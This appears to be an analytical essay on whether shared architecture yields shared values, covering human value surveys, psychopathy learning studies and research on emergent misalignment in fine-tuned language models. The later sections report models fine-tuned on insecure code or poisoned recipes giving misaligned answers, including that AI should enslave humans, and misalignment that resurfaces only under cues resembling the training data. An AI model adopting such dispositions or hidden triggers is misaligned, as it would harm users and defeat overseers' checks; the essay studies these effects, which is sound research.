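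The advantage of a shared structure has limits. A machine might use a humanlike structure to predict exactly what would hurt someone, and still not mind hurting her. A teacher could also wrongly assume that the machine finds smiles rewarding because its memory works like hers, and spend a long time trying to reward it with smiles that have no effect.

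## Evidence on structure and values in people and models

Researchers can test whether shared structure guarantees shared values by comparing the values of systems with the same structure. To test whether structure influences values, they can give systems with different structures the same training and compare the values that result. Identical twins who disagree about the death penalty show that shared biology doesn't guarantee agreement, but not whether a child with a very different brain, raised in the same house, would have disagreed with both of them more.

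### How much people's values differ

*Worldwide divergence of values* finds that countries' average answers to questions about values have moved apart. It uses the World Values Survey, which has polled people around the world since the early 1980s. The analysis covers 76 countries that took part more than once and 40 questions that every round included. It puts all answers on a scale from 0 to 1, averages them by country and calculates the standard deviation of those averages for each round. If two countries' averages on a question moved from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.3 and 0.7, the standard deviation would rise from 0.1 to 0.2. Human brains can't have evolved much in forty years, so the divergence is presumably due to what people experienced and learned.

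Most of the variation in values is between people in the same country. A population's total variance is the variance of the country averages plus the average variance within countries. Suppose that in the first round of the example, people differ from their country's average with a standard deviation of 0.25. The variance within countries is then 0.0625 and the variance between them 0.01, so nationality accounts for about 14% of the total. The real share seems to be low too. According to *Burnout among psychotherapists*, Fischer and Schwartz studied 67 countries and found that nationality explained a negligible part of the variation in people's ratings of values. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) reports that earlier research found much more variation within countries than between them.

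If all these people have the same cognitive architecture, as ACT-R and the Common Model assume, this variation shows that a shared architecture doesn't guarantee shared values. Differences within a country are harder to interpret than changes over time, because neighbours differ in inherited temperament as well as in upbringing. Surveys also can't detect values that nobody thought to ask about. All 40 questions concern things that some people care about, so the answers don't show how far the values of a machine with a human architecture could differ from ours.

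People who give a value the same rating can also understand it differently. In a study of 630 students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, Hanel and colleagues found several differences between countries in the behaviours students used to illustrate a value. Two students might both rate helpfulness highly, though one is thinking of lending money to a cousin and the other of giving directions to a tourist.

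### Psychopathy

People with psychopathy, a personality pattern marked by callousness and shallow emotion, are a harder case because their brains may have a different architecture. If they do, their indifference to others would suggest that architecture influences values, rather than show that the same architecture can support different values.

Psychopathy often involves problems with learning. In *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019) tried to identify which part of learning is affected. They gave 43 undergraduates, and then another 55 students, a task in which responding or not responding led to rewards or punishments. Students with stronger psychopathic traits did no worse on the task. They then fitted learning models to the students' choices, using the same kind of update rule as ACT-R's utilities but with separate learning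 rates for outcomes that were better and worse than expected. When losses were at stake, students with stronger traits had a lower learning rate for better-than-expected outcomes, such as escaping a penalty.

Suppose someone expects to lose 10 points each time she takes an action, but the action no longer carries a penalty. With a learning rate of 0.2, her estimate rises from −10 to −8 after one try and to about −1.1 after ten. With a rate of 0.05, it rises to −9.5 after one try and to about −6 after ten. After a hundred tries, both estimates are close to zero, so learners with the same mechanism but these different rates reach the same conclusion given enough experience.

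In most people, a friend's distress may act as a punishment, so they learn to avoid causing it. If someone with psychopathy lacks this signal, she could hurt her friends a thousand times without it ever starting to bother her, whatever her learning rate. This would be a difference in architecture only if innate rewards count as part of the architecture.

Oba and colleagues' result favours a difference of settings, but only for the kind of learning they tested. The rewards and punishments were the students' own, so the task couldn't test whether other people's distress affected them. The participants were also students with varying degrees of psychopathic traits rather than diagnosed patients, and the difference appeared only in an estimate from a fitted model. A better test would have people with and without psychopathy learn from harm to someone else over many trials. If those with psychopathy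 learned slowly but eventually caught up, that would suggest different settings. If they learned normally from their own losses but never from the other person's distress, that would suggest a missing signal.

### One model, different lessons

Researchers can copy a language model exactly, so they don't have to assume that the systems they compare started out alike. Jan Betley and colleagues relied on this in a 2025 experiment, which *Nature* published in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws. The answers didn't warn the users, who hadn't asked for insecure code.

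Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, whereas the original model never did. For example, when asked for its philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley's team called this effect *emergent misalignment*.

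*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets that help to identify the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset caused broad misalignment in the original tests. Betley's team suggested that the second dataset is harmless because one can explain the assistant's answers without assuming that it means harm.

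The rates depend on the questions and the scoring. Another language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent but scores below 30 for alignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) notes that the 20% figure comes from eight selected questions. On 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

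The fine-tuned models all had the same network design, starting weights and training method, so none of these guarantees that a model will give harmless answers. It is less clear that the models had different values. A model that recommends robbing a bank in answer to a question might not pursue crime if it had the chance, and one that gives mostly harmless answers isn't consistently malicious. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can change a broad disposition, but it does not show whether the model pursues anything for its own sake.

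### How a narrow lesson spreads

Training a model on code could change its answers about history if the model learned something about the kind of character it was playing. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such a change in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into components that people can often interpret. One component, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

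Nadaf tested whether this kind of structure exists before the harmful training. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, process the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the model's activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The patterns of difference overlapped across four unrelated subjects, including code. When Nadaf removed these patterns from the model's activity throughout harmful fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing random patterns of the same size had no effect. Adding the persona patterns to the original model, without any fine-tuning, raised its rate of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

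However, removing the patterns also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the method may have prevented the training from working at all, rather than only stopping its effects from spreading. Betley's control also failed on this smaller model. The model gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after fine-tuning on the teaching version, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% after fine-tuning on insecure code.

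Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that a model fine-tuned on harmful data acquires an evil persona. They used the original model's activity to measure how similar each test question was to the harmful training data. Fine-tuned models tended to give less harmful answers to questions that were less similar to that data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that had only been told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern. Changing the format of the training examples but not the content, for instance from requests for advice to requests for code, cut misalignment by about half.

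Li and colleagues also found that the direction in a network's activity associated with misalignment differs between training datasets. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 15.28%. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that every harmful dataset activates the same evil persona. Nadaf found that separately trained models shared a direction, but all of them were trained on bad advice, and Li and colleagues also found similar directions for different kinds of bad advice.

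Both accounts might be partly right. A model could have several ways of representing a reckless speaker, and harmful training could activate them most strongly on questions similar to the training data. On either account, how far the effects of the training spread depends on representations the model already had. The experiments that refute a guarantee therefore also give some reason to think that a model's learned organisation influences the values it develops.

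### Can further training undo it?

Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed its misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues tested several such remedies and found that the misalignment often returned when a question resembled the harmful training data. In most of their experiments on code, the resemblance came from an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

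| Model and training data | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | With a cue from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

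They found the same effect after training GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the 20% that were for fish dishes contained poison and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Training on harmless examples *after* the insecure code worked much better than mixing the two, leaving a remainder of only 0.41%. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that fast recoveries can be misleading. They trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice, and it seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, however, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They studied only one model in detail, but length is easy to overlook, and other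 reports of quick recovery need the same check.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies only the network design. A limited search found no study that trains different designs on the same data in the same way and then measures their values. The closest work either compares designs without measuring values or measures misalignment in models that differ in many ways.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure to fine-tune eight open models on 13 harmful datasets, then scored them on eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Fine-tuning on harmless versions of 12 of the datasets, with the same prompts, caused almost no misalignment. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. But the models had been trained on different text before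 the study, so these differences can't be attributed to their network designs.

Studies in the first group mostly compare transformers with state-space models such as Mamba. A transformer uses attention, while a state-space model compresses what it has read into a fixed-size running summary. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) finds that different designs use substantially different mechanisms to retrieve information from a text. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) compares the concepts that one model of each type represents while reading the same Wikipedia articles.

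*Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) measures how often two models agree about which item in a set is most similar to a given one. In the final layer, pairs of transformers agreed 39% of the time on one set of items, and pairs that included Mamba agreed 23% of the time. Even the weakest Mamba pair agreed at least 35 times as often as chance. If the difference between transformer and Mamba pairs comes from architecture, it might affect how a lesson spreads, since Li and colleagues found that misalignment follows similarity. These studies don't show whether it does.

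To find out, researchers could train a transformer and a state-space model from scratch on the same text, then fine-tune copies of each on insecure and on secure code. The effect of the design would be

(*T*<sub>insecure</sub> − *T*<sub>secure</sub>) − (*S*<sub>insecure</sub> − *S*<sub>secure</sub>),

where *T* and *S* are the rates of misaligned answers from the transformer and the state-space model. If the transformer's rates were 20% and 0% and the state-space model's were 12% and 1%, the difference would be 9 percentage points. It would count as evidence only if it were larger than the differences between repeated runs of the same design.

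Keeping the training constant would be difficult. A learning rate that suits one design may be poor for another, so the researchers would have to choose between identical settings and the best settings for each. One model might also be more capable than the other, and a model that can't write coherent answers will have a low rate of misalignment regardless of its values. Until someone runs such an experiment, the size of any effect of network design on a model's values remains unknown.

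### Similar representations and shared concepts

A separate line of research tests whether AI systems learn human values more easily when their representations are similar to people's. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) asked people to judge the value of actions described in words and how similar the actions were to one another. AI agents then chose among the actions and received rewards based on the value judgements. The experiments covered ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. Agents whose representations of similarity were closer to people's explored more safely and generalised better to new actions.

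A simple learner shows why this might happen. Suppose it has learned that returning a lost wallet is worth 10 and keeping one is worth −10. It estimates the value of a new action by averaging these values, weighted by similarity. People would probably say that keeping the extra change a cashier gave you by mistake is a lot like keeping the wallet. If the learner gives keeping the wallet a weight of 0.8 and returning it a weight of 0.2, it estimates −6 and avoids keeping the change without trying it. A learner that considers the new action equally similar to both estimates its value at 0, and may keep the change to find out what happens.

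The learner's values come from the rewards. If we reverse the two rewards, the learner with humanlike similarities estimates that keeping the change is worth 6, and so generalises dishonesty just as efficiently. Humanlike representations can help a system learn human values, but they don't determine which values it learns. These representations don't have to come from a humanlike architecture, since Wynn and colleagues obtained similarity judgements from language models.

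Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue that some similarity is necessary. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what someone values from what she does. Imagine a shopper who always buys the more expensive of two coffees because it is Fairtrade. A machine without that concept might conclude that she likes blue packaging, and buy her blue packets of everything. More data may not correct the mistake if every Fairtrade coffee in the shop happens to be blue. Rane and colleagues propose that the machine should infer her concepts and values together. In general terms,

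*P*(concepts, values | choices) ∝ *P*(choices | concepts, values) × *P*(concepts, values).

The machine can then allow for the possibility that she is using a distinction it lacks. In a later paper, *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) extend the argument beyond this kind of learning, drawing on philosophy and cognitive science. The argument is convincing for values that depend on a particular concept, but some useful agreement needs very little shared understanding. For example, a guide dog keeps its owner away from traffic without any concept of a road accident.

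*Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of alignment. *Strong alignment* requires a system to understand people's intentions and reason about what actions will cause, so that it can recognise when a situation threatens human values. *Weak alignment* means giving statistically satisfactory answers in common situations. They also report that, in the language models they examined, the words closest in meaning to some human values differ from the ones people would choose. Word associations are a crude measure of understanding, though, and a model might use a word well in context despite its odd associations.

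Weak alignment, like weak equivalence, concerns outputs. Khamassi and colleagues allow the abilities needed for strong alignment to be humanlike or quite different from ours, so strong alignment doesn't require strong equivalence. If it consists only of these abilities, it doesn't guarantee good motives either, because a system can understand people without caring about them. The model trained on poisoned fish recipes shows the danger of relying on weak alignment.
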